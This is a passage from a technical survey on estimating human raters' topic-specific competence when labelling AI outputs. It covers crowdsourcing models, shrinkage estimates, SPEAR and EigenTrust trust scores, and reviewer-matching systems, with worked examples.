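A topic model can also improve the inferred labels without estimating competence separately for each topic. *Making the Most of Crowdsourced Document Annotations* (Felt, Ringger and colleagues, 2015) uses topics to help predict each document's true label, but gives each rater a single confusion matrix. With simulated raters sorting messages into 20 newsgroups, this model needed 85,000 labels to get 95% of the messages right, compared with 168,000 for a version of Dawid–Skene that ignored the text. The words of a message were a strong clue to its label in this test because the label was the newsgroup. The words of a medical answer show that it is about medicine, but they are a much weaker clue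 to whether it is correct.

Because the model learns topics and labels together, its topics may reflect the labels instead of the subject matter, which is a problem if a developer wants to use them to measure competence. Felt and colleagues note that when a similar model learns from film reviews labelled by sentiment, its topics cluster around emotional words. A model that learned from quality ratings could likewise produce a topic made up of polished answers. Learning the topics from the prompts alone avoids this.

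A fourth option is to use text embeddings, which turn each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Li and colleagues, for instance, average the embeddings of the words in a sentence. A developer can feed these numbers into a model of competence, or cluster the texts and name the clusters afterwards. Without names, it is hard to explain to raters why they no longer receive certain items, or to notice that a supposed topic is really a style of writing.

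### The cost of fine topics

Two hundred raters and 20 topics make 4,000 rater–topic pairs. Collecting 20 labels for each pair would take 80,000 labels, or 16,000 items if five raters judge each item.

Even with 20 items per rater in each topic, the sampling error is large. If a rater's true competence in a topic is 0.8 and the developer knows the answers to all 20 items, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 20), or about 0.09. A 95% interval runs from roughly 0.62 to 0.98. To halve the standard error, the developer would need four times as many labels, or 320,000 in all.

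Picking the raters with the best records makes the error more harmful. Suppose all 200 raters have a true competence of 80% in some topic. After 20 items each, about two will have a perfect record by luck, and about six will have scored 60% or less. A developer who trusted the raw scores would assign the topic's items to the first group and stop assigning them to the second, which would gain nothing because all the raters are equally competent.

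The error is larger still when the answers are unknown. At the rate in the earlier three-rater example, 20 shared items give only about as much information as three gold questions, though more raters per item would reduce the error.

Estimating each topic separately also requires the conditions from the previous section to hold within every topic. The assumption that raters are right more often than not, which rules out the mirror solution, is most doubtful in specialised topics that few raters know.

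### Competence as a function of the item

One way to need fewer labels is to describe each item by a few features and estimate how a rater's competence changes with them. Yan, Rosales and colleagues (2010), in *Modeling annotator expertise*, introduced a model of this kind. Yan, Rosales and colleagues (2013), in *Learning from multiple annotators with varying expertise*, give the probability that rater t labels an item with features x correctly as

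η_t(x) = 1 / [1 + exp(−w_t·x − γ_t)]

The number γ_t sets the rater's starting level, and the weights w_t give the effect of each feature. If the only feature is 1 for medical items and 0 for legal ones, the pharmacist has γ = 0, which gives 50% on law, and w = 2.2, which gives 90% on medicine. With one such feature for every topic, the model is equivalent to estimating a separate competence for each topic. It needs fewer labels than separate estimates would only when there are fewer features than topics, or when several topics share features.

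A second formula of the same form predicts the true label from the features, and EM fits both formulas together, using gradient methods as in GLAD. Estimated competence can fall below 50%, so the model can describe a rater whom certain items mislead. Its main limitation is that as a feature increases, a rater's competence can only rise or only fall. If the feature is the patient's age, the model can't describe a rater who is good with children and the elderly but poor with other adults.

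In a simulation on four public datasets, Yan and colleagues divided the items into five clusters and created five labelers, each perfect in one cluster and wrong 35% of the time elsewhere. Classifiers trained with the model reached areas under the ROC curve of 0.83 to 0.93 without any known answers, compared with 0.90 to 0.95 when all the training answers were known. Labels from specialists can replace most of an answer key under these conditions, which include independent errors and specialties that match the items' features.

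Yan and colleagues tested the model with five cardiologists, using 220 ultrasound cases and 24 image features. For each training case, the model picked the cardiologist it rated best, and a classifier trained on those labels did better than one trained on labels from randomly picked cardiologists. However, nobody knew the correct diagnoses, so they used the majority vote of the same five cardiologists as the truth. The result therefore shows that the model could find the cardiologist closest to the majority. If one cardiologist was right and the other four were wrong, picking that cardiologist would have counted against the model.

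A third test used 75 breast cases with biopsy results, each labelled by three radiologists. The model did better than each radiologist and better than a classifier trained on their majority vote. Its area under the curve was 0.82 when it trained without known answers and 0.88 when it trained with 20% of them. But only 30 of the cases (40%) were used for training, so the evidence is slight.

Li and colleagues replace the formula with a neural network. The network takes the rater's identity and a representation of the text, and returns the probability that the rater is reliable on that item. A reliable rater gives the correct label, and an unreliable one picks a label at random. A rater with a reliability of 0.8 on a yes/no item therefore has a 90% chance of being right. Reliability can't fall below zero, so, like β, it can't describe a rater who does worse than guessing.

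In a test of this approach, nine simulated raters sorted questions into six classes. Six were narrow experts, each always right in one class and less accurate in the rest. For five of them, at least 99 of the 100 questions on which the expert's estimated reliability was highest came from the expert's own class. The sixth was an expert on abbreviations, a class with only 86 of the more than 5,000 questions. Only 40 of that expert's top 100 were about abbreviations, which shows that a specialist in a rare topic is much harder to identify.

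This does not yet show that the model could choose a rater for a new item, because Li and colleagues calculated these reliabilities after the model had seen the rater's label. A label that matched the inferred answer raised the score. Even for the simulated adversary, who was wrong 80% of the time, the 100 labels with the highest reliability were all correct. The specialties were also classes of answer, which an ordinary confusion matrix can represent. Plain Dawid–Skene scored 98.3 on F1, a measure of label accuracy with a maximum of 100, while the best version of the new model scored 99.0.

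The gain was smaller on real data. In a set of 800 sentence pairs, 164 crowdworkers had judged whether one sentence followed from the other. The new model scored 93.0, Dawid–Skene 92.6, a majority vote 91.9 and the model of Yan and colleagues 90.4. The task was easy for ordinary raters, so expertise could make little difference. Li and colleagues stopped training early because the labels eventually got worse even while the model's objective improved. A developer without an answer key would find it hard to tell when to stop.

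### Several dimensions of skill

Raters can differ in ways that no list of topics contains. Welinder, Branson and colleagues, in *The Multidimensional Wisdom of Crowds*, give each item a position in an abstract space and estimate that position from the labels alone, without looking at the item. If x_i is the position of item i, rater j answers yes with probability

Φ(w_j·x_i − τ_j)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. The direction of w_j shows which properties of the items the rater pays attention to, and its length shows how consistently. The threshold τ_j shows how reluctant the rater is to say yes. Items near the rater's dividing line are hard for that rater, but may be easy for someone who pays attention to another property.

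In the main test, crowdworkers said whether there was a duck in each of 240 photographs, with 40 workers per photograph. The model found three groups of workers. One separated ducks from everything else, another counted grebes as ducks, and the third counted both grebes and geese as ducks. The model labelled 75.4% of the photographs correctly, compared with 68.3% for a majority vote and 60.4% for GLAD, the earlier model with one ability per rater. Welinder and colleagues had expected GLAD to do badly where raters differ in how readily they say yes, because GLAD doesn't account for that difference.

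These groups differ in what they take a duck to be, so the dimensions are not topics in the ordinary sense. For AI outputs, such a model might separate raters who reward correct answers from raters who reward long ones, which a split by topic would miss. The model wouldn't show which group was right, because it starts from a weak assumption that raters lean towards the truth. It also needs many labels. The duck test used 9,600 labels for 240 photographs, and in simulations a model with two dimensions needed more data than a model with one.

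### How DOCS estimates and uses competence by domain

DOCS gives each rater a separate competence estimate for each domain, which is easier to interpret than a set of weights. Once each item has a domain vector, the system proceeds in four steps.

**Starting values.** Each new worker first answers gold questions, which DOCS chooses so that their mix of domains resembles that of the whole set. The experiments used 20 gold questions per dataset, or about five per domain if there are four equally common domains. Five answers give only a rough starting estimate, since the standard error at a competence of 0.8 is 0.18.

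**Inferring the answer.** DOCS first works out the probability of each answer as if the item belonged wholly to one domain, and then averages the results using the domain vector. In the basketball example, worker 1 says yes and workers 2 and 3 say no. Their competences are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 in sports, and 0.6, 0.3 and 0.9 in films. If the question is about sports, the probability of yes is

(0.9 × 0.4 × 0.7) / (0.9 × 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.3) = 0.93

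The same calculation for films gives 0.28. The weighted average is 0.78 × 0.93 + 0.22 × 0.28, or 0.79, so the sports expert outweighs the other two. The calculation assumes that workers err independently and that all answers are equally likely beforehand.

**Updating competence.** A worker's competence in a domain is the average probability that their answers are right, weighted by how much each item belongs to the domain. For example, a worker might answer one item with a sports share of 0.9 and a 0.95 probability of being right, and another with a sports share of 0.05 and a 0.3 probability of being right. Their competence in sports is then (0.9 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.3) / (0.9 + 0.05), or 0.92. The second item has little effect because its sports share is small. DOCS repeats this step and the previous one until the estimates stabilize, usually within 20 rounds.

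The system also stores the sum of the shares, which serves as the number of items behind each estimate. When a worker returns for a new project, DOCS averages the old and new estimates, weighted by these numbers. A worker estimated at 80% on ten earlier items and 60% on five new ones gets (0.8 × 10 + 0.6 × 5) / 15, or about 73%.

**Assigning items.** When a worker asks for items, DOCS assigns the ones where it expects the worker's answers to reduce uncertainty the most. It measures uncertainty by entropy, −Σ s·ln(s), where s is the probability of each possible answer. A yes/no item at 50–50 has an entropy of 0.69. One label from a worker with a competence of 0.9 would reduce it by 0.37, while one from a worker at 0.6 would reduce it by only 0.02. An item already at 99% has an entropy of 0.06, so even an expert's label could reduce it very little.

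Zheng and colleagues tested the system on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, using four sets of questions (360, 400, 1,000 and 328). They collected ten answers per question and paid ten cents for each batch of 20. They ran six methods on the same answers, with the same gold questions for each method. Majority voting was the least accurate. Dawid–Skene and another method without domains did better, and the methods with domains did better still. DOCS was the most accurate on all four sets, even though the other two methods with domains received the correct domain of every question.

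In a comparison of assignment methods, six methods each chose three questions for every arriving worker, who answered all 18 in random order. Each method received the same total number of answers, and DOCS was again the most accurate on every set. It also beat a version that matched workers to domains but ignored whether a question was already settled. Part of DOCS's advantage over random assignment therefore comes from not collecting more labels on settled questions, which is unrelated to worker expertise.

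These experiments are the most direct evidence here that estimating separate competences for broad domains can improve the inferred answers. They are weaker evidence for estimates based on peers alone, since DOCS became considerably more accurate when it had some gold questions to start from, with the improvement levelling off at about 20 gold questions. The questions were also short and factual, with a few fixed answers to choose from, so the results may not carry over to tasks such as comparing two long answers to a legal question.

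Zheng and colleagues also report that the estimated competences came close to the workers' real scores once a worker had answered 80 or more questions. But they calculated the real scores from the workers' answers to the same questions. This comparison tests how well DOCS infers a worker's record on those questions, but doesn't account for sampling error, which can make that record differ from the worker's lasting competence.

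### Shrinkage towards the overall score

A developer can reduce the damage from short records by pulling each topic estimate towards the rater's overall score. Treat the overall score p₀ as if it were worth m labels in the topic. If the rater then gets k of n items right, the estimate is

(m·p₀ + k) / (m + n)

If a rater has an overall competence of 0.75 and gets nine out of ten labels right in medicine, the formula with a weight of 20 labels gives (20 × 0.75 + 9) / 30, or 0.80, compared with a raw score of 0.90. If the rater later reaches 90 out of 100, the estimate rises to 0.875. The formula works like the prior of Raykar and colleagues, but is centred on the rater's own overall score. DOCS combines old and new records in a similar way, but only within a domain, so it does not pull a specialist's score towards the overall one.

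The right weight depends on how much competence really varies between topics. If a rater's true topic competences have a standard deviation of σ around the overall score, a suitable weight is p₀(1 − p₀)/σ² − 1. For an overall score of 0.75 and nine right out of ten, this gives:

| Standard deviation between topics | Weight of the overall score | Estimate for the topic |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 74 labels | 77% |
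| 9.4 points | 20 labels | 80% |
| 20 points | 3.7 labels | 86% |

Shrinkage makes estimates too low for real specialists. With a weight of 20, a pharmacist with an overall score of 70% and nine right out of ten in medicine gets an estimate of 77%, even if the true figure is 90%. After 45 right out of 50, the estimate is still only 84%. The developer accepts this error to avoid promoting many raters who were just lucky.

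If a topic is harder for everyone, the developer should lower p₀ for that topic by the average drop in accuracy. Otherwise the formula will overestimate raters' competence there. If the correct answers are inferred from peer labels, k and n should count for less than they would with gold questions, because the inferred answers are uncertain.

### Testing whether topic differences are real

A split-half test shows whether a rater's strengths repeat on new items. The developer randomly divides the items in each topic into two halves and scores every rater on each half. The developer then subtracts the rater's overall level and the topic's average from each score, leaving only the specialty. The correlation between the halves across all rater–topic pairs, r, shows how much of the apparent specialty is stable. If the answers come from EM, the developer has to run it separately on each half, because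 otherwise the same inferred answers could affect both.

This correlation also gives a rough value for the shrinkage weight. With n labels per pair in each half,

m ≈ n(1 − r)/r

With ten labels in each half and a correlation of one third, m is 20. The reliability of the full 20 labels is 2r/(1 + r), or 0.5, so about half the variation between the full scores would be real and half would be sampling error. If r is close to zero, m is very large and the formula returns almost exactly the overall score. A negative r also means the data show no stable specialties.

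The test is worth repeating with early items in one half and late items in the other. *A Survey on Cost Types, Interaction Schemes, and Annotator Performance Models* (Herde, Huseljic and colleagues, 2021) points out that a rater's decisions can change as they tire. If medical items always come at the end of a shift, tiredness will look like a weakness in medicine, even in a random split. Shuffling the topics within each shift prevents this.

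In the other test, the developer sets aside some gold questions, estimates competence from the rest of the data, and predicts whether each rater will answer the set-aside questions correctly. The prediction can use the overall score, the raw topic score or the shrunken topic score. A common penalty is −ln(p), where p is the predicted probability of what actually happened. If a rater has a raw score of 100% after three items, their first mistake brings an infinite penalty, compared with 1.5 for a shrunken score of 78%.

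Without gold questions, the developer can predict a rater's label from the other raters' labels. Yan and colleagues give the formula for this prediction and use it to find raters who answer at random. For example, if the other labels and a yes/no item's features give a 0.9 probability that the correct answer is yes, a rater whose competence in the topic is 0.8 will say yes with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.74. Using the rater's overall competence of 0.7 instead would give 0.66. If topic scores predict set-aside labels better than overall scores do across many items, raters do behave differently from topic to topic.

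Unless the answers are known, neither test shows that the differences are in competence. If the mirror solution gives the pharmacist a medical competence of 10%, as in the earlier example, the split-half correlation will still be high and the model will still predict the labels well.

If topic scores do no better than overall scores on set-aside labels, the developer should use the overall scores, or merge topics and test again. The overall score should also be used for any rater-topic pair with only a few labels, and shrinkage already keeps most of these estimates close to it. With an overall score of 75% and a shrinkage weight of 20, three labels can move the estimate only as low as about 65% or as high as about 78%.

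However, an overall score can be misleading if it comes from one topic. If a pharmacist has only judged medical items and has a score of 90%, the formula would also start them at 90% on law. For a topic a rater has never judged, a better starting point is the average score of other raters when they were new to that topic.

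## Estimating expertise from tags, endorsements and written records

If every newcomer to a topic starts at the same average score, a pharmacist and a copy editor look equally good at judging medical items. To tell them apart before they have labelled anything, a developer needs other evidence, such as the web pages they have tagged, endorsements from colleagues or the papers they have written.

### What a tag shows

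In collaborative tagging, users attach their own keywords to shared items. On Delicious, a bookmarking site popular in the 2000s, a user who saved a web page could tag it "photography" or "economics", and others could find the page through the tag.

A tag shows that the user paid attention to the page, and the choice of word may also show how well the user knows the subject. Psychologists have found that most people call a spruce a tree, while a botanist is more likely to call it a spruce. In *The Wisdom of the Few?*, Lorince, Zorowitz and colleagues (2015) applied this finding to tags. A user who often tags useful pages before other people find them probably follows the subject closely.

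None of this shows that the user can judge whether a page is correct. A copy editor with an interest in health could save hundreds of pages about painkillers, tag them sensibly, and still prefer an answer that gives the wrong dose.

### How SPEAR ranks users

Noll, Au Yeung and colleagues (2009), in *Telling Experts from Spammers*, developed an algorithm called SPEAR (SPamming-resistant Expertise Analysis and Ranking), which ranks the users of one tag by expertise. It assumes that experts collect good documents, that a document is good if experts have collected it, and that experts find good documents before others do. The algorithm works as follows:

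1. For one tag, list every user and document, and the time at which each user tagged each document.
2. Build a matrix with a row for each user and a column for each document. If user i tagged document j, the entry is 1 plus the number of users who tagged the document later. If not, it is 0.
3. Replace each entry with its square root. The result, A_ij, is the user's credit for the document.
4. Give every document a quality q_j of 1. Calculate each user's expertise as e_i = Σ_j A_ij·q_j, and then each document's new quality as q_j = Σ_i A_ij·e_i.
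5. Rescale both sets of scores and repeat step 4 with the new qualities.

Suppose users A, B and C tag document 1 in that order, and C and then A tag document 2. The first round gives these scores:

| User | Credit for document 1 | Credit for document 2 | Expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | √3 = 1.73 | √1 = 1 | 2.73 |
| B | √2 = 1.41 | 0 | 1.41 |
| C | √1 = 1 | √2 = 1.41 | 2.41 |

The quality of document 1 is then 2.73 × 1.73 + 1.41 × 1.41 + 2.41 × 1, or 9.15, and the quality of document 2 is 6.15. If the developer rescales the expertise scores to add up to 1, A has 0.416, B 0.216 and C 0.368. After a few more rounds, the scores settle at 0.417, 0.249 and 0.334. B's score rises because B tagged only document 1, which has the higher quality. The scores are shares of a total, so A's 0.417 doesn't mean that A is right 41.7% of the time.

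The square root limits the reward for a single lucky find. The first of 10,000 users to tag a page gets a credit of 100 instead of 10,000. In the first round, that equals the total credit for being first on 25 pages with 16 taggers each. Without the square root, it would equal the credit for being first on 625 such pages.

SPEAR builds on HITS, Jon Kleinberg's algorithm for ranking web pages. In HITS, every page has a hub score for linking to good pages and an authority score for receiving links from good hubs. In SPEAR, users have only a hub score (their expertise) and documents have only an authority score (their quality), because links run only from users to documents. More importantly, HITS ignores when a user tagged a document. It counts every link as 1, so A and C would tie in the example, since both tagged both documents. Setting the credit to 1 for everyone in Noll's reference code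 turns SPEAR into HITS. Under HITS, a spammer can easily gain a high score by tagging many pages that are already popular.

### Tests on Delicious

Noll and colleagues collected about 2.2 million bookmarks for 50 tags, covering 515,024 users and 71,300 web pages. Nobody knew which users were experts, so they added simulated users and decided beforehand how a good algorithm should rank them, using that ranking as the ground truth.

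For each tag, they added 20 "geeks", 20 "veterans" and 20 "newcomers". Geeks bookmarked 10% of the documents, while veterans and newcomers bookmarked 5%. All three groups preferred popular pages. Geeks and veterans usually tagged a page early, while newcomers tagged at random times. SPEAR generally ranked geeks above veterans and veterans above newcomers. HITS and a simple count of bookmarks also ranked geeks first, but could not separate veterans from newcomers.

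However, the simulated veterans and newcomers differed only in when they tagged, and SPEAR was the only one of the three methods that used timing. The result confirms that the algorithm rewards early tagging as intended, but not that real people who tag early know more.

The researchers also added 20 spammers of each of three types:

| Spammer | Behaviour | Bookmark count | HITS | SPEAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
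| Flooder | Tags 10% of the documents indiscriminately, usually late | Ranked near the top | Not demoted | Demoted |
| Promoter | Makes 50 bookmarks, 95% of them to new pages of its own | Ranked near the top | Demoted | Demoted further |
| Trojan | Tags popular pages late, with 10% of its bookmarks to its own pages | Ranked near the top | Not demoted | Demoted, with none in the top 100 |

The results were less one-sided with real spammers. Of the 50 users with the most bookmarks tagged "mortgage", 30 were spammers. HITS and SPEAR both moved all 30 out of the top 50, though SPEAR ranked them lower. The researchers also looked up SPEAR's top ten users for three topics. The top ten for "semanticweb" included a researcher in the field, and the top two for "javascript" and "programming" were professional software developers. This is encouraging but anecdotal, because the researchers did not do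 a comparable check of the users SPEAR ranked low.

Communications of the ACM quotes Noll as saying that spammers "cannot fake" time information on Delicious. They can't backdate a bookmark, but a program could tag every new page within seconds and collect the credit for those that later become popular. None of the simulated spammers tried this. One person could also run many accounts, and the researchers found groups of accounts with numbered names on Delicious. If 100 such accounts tag the same page, the first gets a credit of 10, the same as if 99 real people had tagged it afterwards.

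Timing is even harder to use for AI outputs, because the developer usually decides who sees an item first. If raters can't see one another's tags, nobody can follow anyone else, and the order of the tags reflects only the order of the queue. SPEAR would make more sense if raters could browse a shared pool of outputs and flag the ones worth examining. Even then, it would measure skill at finding such outputs, which differs from skill at choosing the better of two answers.

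### Do heavy taggers know more?

A few users do much of the tagging. Lorince and colleagues studied Delicious, the photo site Flickr and the music site Last.fm, and defined "supertaggers" as the most active users who together made half of all annotations. Supertaggers were 4.25% of taggers on Delicious, 2.55% on Flickr and 0.97% on Last.fm. If they tag more because they know more, a developer could estimate expertise by counting tags.

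Lorince and colleagues compared users' activity with three measures of expertise. Average SPEAR scores rose with the number of annotations on both Delicious and Last.fm. This is weak evidence that more active users know more, because a SPEAR score is a sum over the documents a user has tagged, so each extra document raises it. The researchers also had to average each user's scores across tags, which SPEAR was not designed for. SPEAR can't be used on Flickr because it requires items tagged by more than one user, and people on Flickr tag their own photos.

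Their second measure was agreement with other users about an item. Each tag's score is the number of other people who gave the item that tag, divided by the count for the item's most popular tag. If 50 people tag a song "jazz" and 11 tag it "bebop", each of the 11 scores 10/50, or 0.2. Average scores rose with activity, then fell among the most prolific taggers. The measure has the same weakness as scoring raters by agreement, because a person who tags the song "bebop" may know more about the music than the 50 who tag it "jazz". Delicious and Last.fm also suggested an item's five most popular tags to users, so a high score may only mean that someone accepted the suggestions.

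The last measure was how specific the tags were. The researchers worked out from the data which tags were narrower versions of others, as "classic rock" is of "rock". Across all annotations, supertaggers' tags were no more specific than other users', but when each tag in a user's vocabulary was counted only once, the most prolific users had slightly more specific vocabularies.

Heavy taggers tag more and use more unusual words, but there is little evidence that they know more, and none of the three measures tests whether they judge anything correctly. Heavy tagging can also indicate spam. Lorince and colleagues cite earlier research in which most of the busiest taggers in one large system were spammers.

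### Passing endorsements through a network

Simply counting endorsements would reward anyone with many friends or fake accounts. In 2003, Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina proposed a better method, EigenTrust, for predicting which computers in a file-sharing network would send genuine files. Like HITS, it updates scores repeatedly and gives more weight to endorsements from those with high scores.

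To apply it to raters, let s_ij be the number of rater j's judgements that rater i approved, minus the number that i disapproved. EigenTrust sets negative values to zero and divides each rater's endorsements by their total:

c_ij = max(s_ij, 0) / Σ_k max(s_ik, 0)

Everyone therefore has the same amount of endorsement to give, and nobody gains influence by approving more work. The trust in rater j is then

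t_j = (1 − a)·Σ_i c_ij·t_i + a·p_j

The values p_j divide a fixed share of trust, a, among people the developer has already vetted, and are zero for everyone else. The developer repeats the calculation until the scores stop changing.

Suppose the developer has vetted only the pharmacist for medical items, and a is 0.2. The pharmacist gives 90% of their endorsement to a nurse and 10% to account X, and the nurse endorses only the pharmacist. X and another account, Y, belong to the same person and endorse only each other. The pharmacist ends up with 47% of the trust, the nurse with 34%, and X and Y together with 19%. X and Y would have no trust without the pharmacist's careless endorsement of X.

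Without the fixed share for vetted people, X and Y would eventually hold all the trust, because they receive it from the pharmacist and never pass it on to anyone else. Raising a to 0.5 cuts their share to 6%, but it also makes trust fade faster for honest raters who are several endorsements away from a vetted person. After three endorsements, 12.5% of the trust is left, compared with 51% when a is 0.2.

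The network should also be specific to a topic, since the pharmacist may trust a lawyer on tenancies but not on painkillers. However, this leaves fewer endorsements behind each score. EigenTrust also uses one score for doing good work and for recognising it in others, which assumes that people who are good at one are good at the other. Research on scientific peer review suggests this may not be true.

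### Scoring reviewers instead of counting their credentials

*Paper scoring through individual reviewer quality estimates for Open Peer Review* (Zahorodnii, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2025) analysed a 2023 computational neuroscience conference where 589 authors scored one another's 527 abstracts. Each abstract received about nine reviews. Two reviewers' scores for the same abstract had a correlation of only 0.161, so the score depended a great deal on who reviewed it.

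The researchers measured people's quality as authors by the average score of their abstracts, and their quality as reviewers by how close the scores they gave were to the other reviewers' average. The two were unrelated, with a correlation of −0.023 across 539 people. The reviewers closest to the average were those whose own abstracts had received middling scores. Giving more weight to successful authors did not improve the combined scores.

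The result doesn't rule out a modest link, because both measures are noisy and noise hides weak relationships. There was also no correct answer for any abstract, so someone who alone recognised an underrated one would count as a poor reviewer. Still, the result is a reason to be cautious about assigning items to raters by reputation. A person's success in a field may reveal little about how they judge other people's work, perhaps because, as Zahorodnii and colleagues suggest, they aren't rewarded for reviewing carefully.

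Reviewers' earlier scores were more useful. The researchers estimated how far each reviewer's scores on other abstracts typically were from the average (σ), and weighted the reviewer's score by 1/σ². A reviewer who is usually off by 0.1 then counts four times as much as one who is usually off by 0.2. This weighting cut the mean squared error in predicting an abstract's average score from 0.055 to 0.046.

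They then examined a different source, readers' ratings of the reviews themselves, much as peers could rate the reasons that raters of AI outputs give for their judgements. They tested the idea only in a simulation, where each person wrote about three reviews a year and rated about ten other reviewers. The system grouped reviewers by their average rating from readers, estimated each group's accuracy, and weighted the group's scores by that estimate.

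With three reviews per paper, using readers' ratings gave better estimates of the papers' true quality than a plain average did. Weighting each reviewer by their own distance from the average did worse than a plain average with so few reviews, and needed about 20 per paper to catch up. Readers' ratings are therefore most promising when labels are scarce, as they are in narrow topics. A thumbs up or down worked almost as well as a detailed score.

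However, the simulation favours the method because it assumes, as EigenTrust does, that good reviewers are also good at rating other reviewers. It also assumes that readers make random errors but don't share a bias. Real readers may all prefer confident, well-written explanations, and could then rate the lawyer's eloquent defence of the wrong dose above the pharmacist's terse correction.

Unreliable users also make the ratings less accurate. In simulations where up to 80% of users gave random scores, those users rated one another too, and many received high ratings by chance. They acted independently, but real users could agree to approve one another's reviews. Such coordination is also a concern for Community Notes, where users of the social network X rate notes on posts.

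### Profiles from likes

In *Pick-A-Crowd*, Difallah, Demartini and Cudré-Mauroux (2013) built a Facebook app that assigned small paid tasks to people according to the pages they had liked. More than 170 workers joined, and together they had liked over 12,000 different pages. The best version used the task description as a search query over those pages. Each matching page counted as a vote for the workers who liked it, and the top workers received the task.

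The researchers tested the system on 320 questions about football, actors, music, authors, films, anime and cricket. A majority vote of the five best-matched workers was right 85% of the time on average. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, where tasks went to whoever took them first, the best average accuracy was 66%, with three workers per question.

Much of the gain came from cricket, on which the first-come workers got almost nothing right and the matched workers scored 72%. Without cricket, the matched workers averaged about 87% and the first-come workers about 77%. On anime, the matched workers did worse, scoring 84% compared with 94% for the first-come workers. The two groups were also recruited differently, so it would have been better to compare the matched workers with workers chosen at random within the app.

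Workers with more than about 30 relevant likes tended to be accurate, but having few likes predicted little because many accurate workers had incomplete profiles. Developers can therefore use likes to find good raters but should not exclude anyone for having few. Likes are also better suited to questions that fans can answer. Someone who likes many films may well recognise an actor, but liking pages about health is much weaker evidence of knowing the right dose of a painkiller. Once workers learn that likes lead to paid tasks, they can also easily add enough to qualify.

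### Profiles from publications

Conferences face a similar assignment problem when they match papers with reviewers. *RATE* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses a language model to extract keywords from each paper a reviewer has published in the past two years. It joins the keywords into one profile and keeps repetitions, so a subject the reviewer often writes about counts for more. An embedding model then compares the profile with the new paper.

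Using one profile per reviewer avoids giving too much weight to a single paper. If the system scored reviewers by their most similar publication alone, someone who once helped with a paper on graph learning could rank as an expert on the topic.

RATE trains its embedding model without human labels, using a standard keyword-matching formula to find good and bad matches. It was tested on two sets of self-ratings, including a new one in which researchers read the titles and abstracts of recent papers and rated their own expertise on a five-point scale. Given two reviewers for a paper, or two papers for a reviewer, RATE picked the one with the higher self-rating 77.41% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An older method based on word frequencies reached 71.49%, so simple word matching provides most of the improvement over guessing.

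In *MERIT*, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) try to separate the expertise needed to review a paper from incidental overlap with a reviewer's publications. If a paper proposes a new training algorithm and tests it on a well-known benchmark, a benchmark specialist has relevant publications but may be unable to judge the algorithm. They therefore use a language model to write three to six criteria for each paper. One or two are core criteria with a weight of 5, and the others have a weight of 3 or 4. A reviewer is suitable if their publications show expertise in at least one core criterion and at least one other.

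A smaller language model learns to make this decision. During training, another model checks whether its analysis addresses each criterion and whether its decision follows from the evidence. The reward is

R = s_dec · (Σ_j w_j·m_j / Σ_j w_j)

where w_j is the weight of criterion j, m_j is 1 if the analysis addresses it and 0 if not, and s_dec is 1 if the decision follows from the evidence and 0 if not. With weights of 5, 4 and 3, an analysis that addresses the first two criteria earns 9/12, or 0.75. If its decision contradicts its own evidence, it earns nothing.

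For 71.64% of pairs, the trained model's decision matched the reviewer's own view of whether they were an expert, up from 67.08% before training. Running the model on every possible pair would take too much computation, so the researchers used its decisions to train a faster embedding model. The faster model ordered 77.81% of pairs correctly, compared with 76.91% for RATE on the same test. The gain is small, but listing the required expertise could be useful for AI outputs that involve several subjects.

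Both systems predict how much expertise people think they have. Neither study checked whether the chosen reviewers wrote better reviews, and the conference data show that assuming so would be risky. Both systems also ignore the order of a paper's authors, so a minor contributor gets as much credit as the lead author. A reviewer could exploit this by becoming a co-author on many papers in a desired field. They could also exploit RATE's use of repetition by publishing several thin papers on one subject, though either tactic takes far more effort than liking pages.

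### Starting a new rater

Of these sources, a publication record is the best starting point for specialised subjects, because it is specific to a topic, hard to fake and available before a rater has labelled anything. But few people have one. Liu and colleagues warn that RATE is less reliable for people with few publications, and MERIT's training data included only reviewers with at least three. A practising pharmacist may have published nothing. Likes could be used instead for popular culture, but would be of little use for medicine or law.

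An endorsement can help a newcomer whom a vetted rater already knows, but an equally skilled newcomer without such a contact would start with no trust. SPEAR needs a history of public tagging, which most people lack. Only about 28% of the Last.fm users in Lorince and colleagues' sample had ever tagged anything.

Readers can score a person's written work without an answer key, but they need some work to score. A developer could ask newcomers to judge a few sample outputs and explain their choices, then have vetted raters score the explanations. In the simulation by Zahorodnii and colleagues, starting the platform with the best reviewers improved the results for several years, although the advantage gradually faded. A newcomer could still cheat by having someone else, or a language model, write the explanations.

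Whichever source the developer uses, the starting estimate in the shrinkage formula can be the average accuracy of earlier raters with a similar profile. Suppose earlier raters with medical publications averaged 80% on their first medical items, and those without averaged 65%. If the starting estimate carries the same weight as 20 labels, a published newcomer who gets five of the first ten gold questions right moves from 80% to (20 × 0.80 + 5) / 30, or 70%. An unpublished pharmacist who gets nine right moves from 65% to 73%, which is now the higher estimate.

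## When raters agree for the wrong reason

Once a new rater has labelled enough items, peer labels outweigh the starting estimate of the rater's competence. This makes the updated estimate less accurate if the peers share a mistake. Suppose two novices and an expert judge whether each of 200 medical answers is correct, and the novices have the same misconception about painkillers. The novices agree with each other on 95% of the answers, and the expert agrees with each of them on 60%.

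The rescaled agreement rates are 0.90, 0.20 and 0.20. For each novice, the three-rater formula gives (2p − 1)² = 0.90 × 0.20 / 0.20 = 0.90, so p is 0.97. For the expert, it gives 0.20 × 0.20 / 0.90 = 0.044, so p is 0.61. A developer who believed these numbers would send medical items to the novices. But the same labels also fit an expert who is always right:

| Labels | Answers | If the raters err independently | If the expert is always right |
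|---|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 115 | All three are right on nearly all | All three are right |
| The novices agree and the expert dissents | 75 | The novices are right on nearly all | The expert is right |
| The novices disagree and the expert sides with one | 10 | The expert is right on about 6 | The expert is right |

If the expert is always right, each novice is right on 120 answers, or 60%. Two raters with 60% accuracy who erred independently would agree on only 52% of the answers. The novices agree on 95% because they are usually wrong about the same ones. The formula assumes independent errors, so it can account for that much agreement only by estimating that both novices are nearly perfect. Dawid–Skene has the same problem. The two explanations, that the novices share errors or that they are nearly perfect, predict exactly the same counts, so more labels from these three raters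 would not show which is true.

### Where shared errors come from

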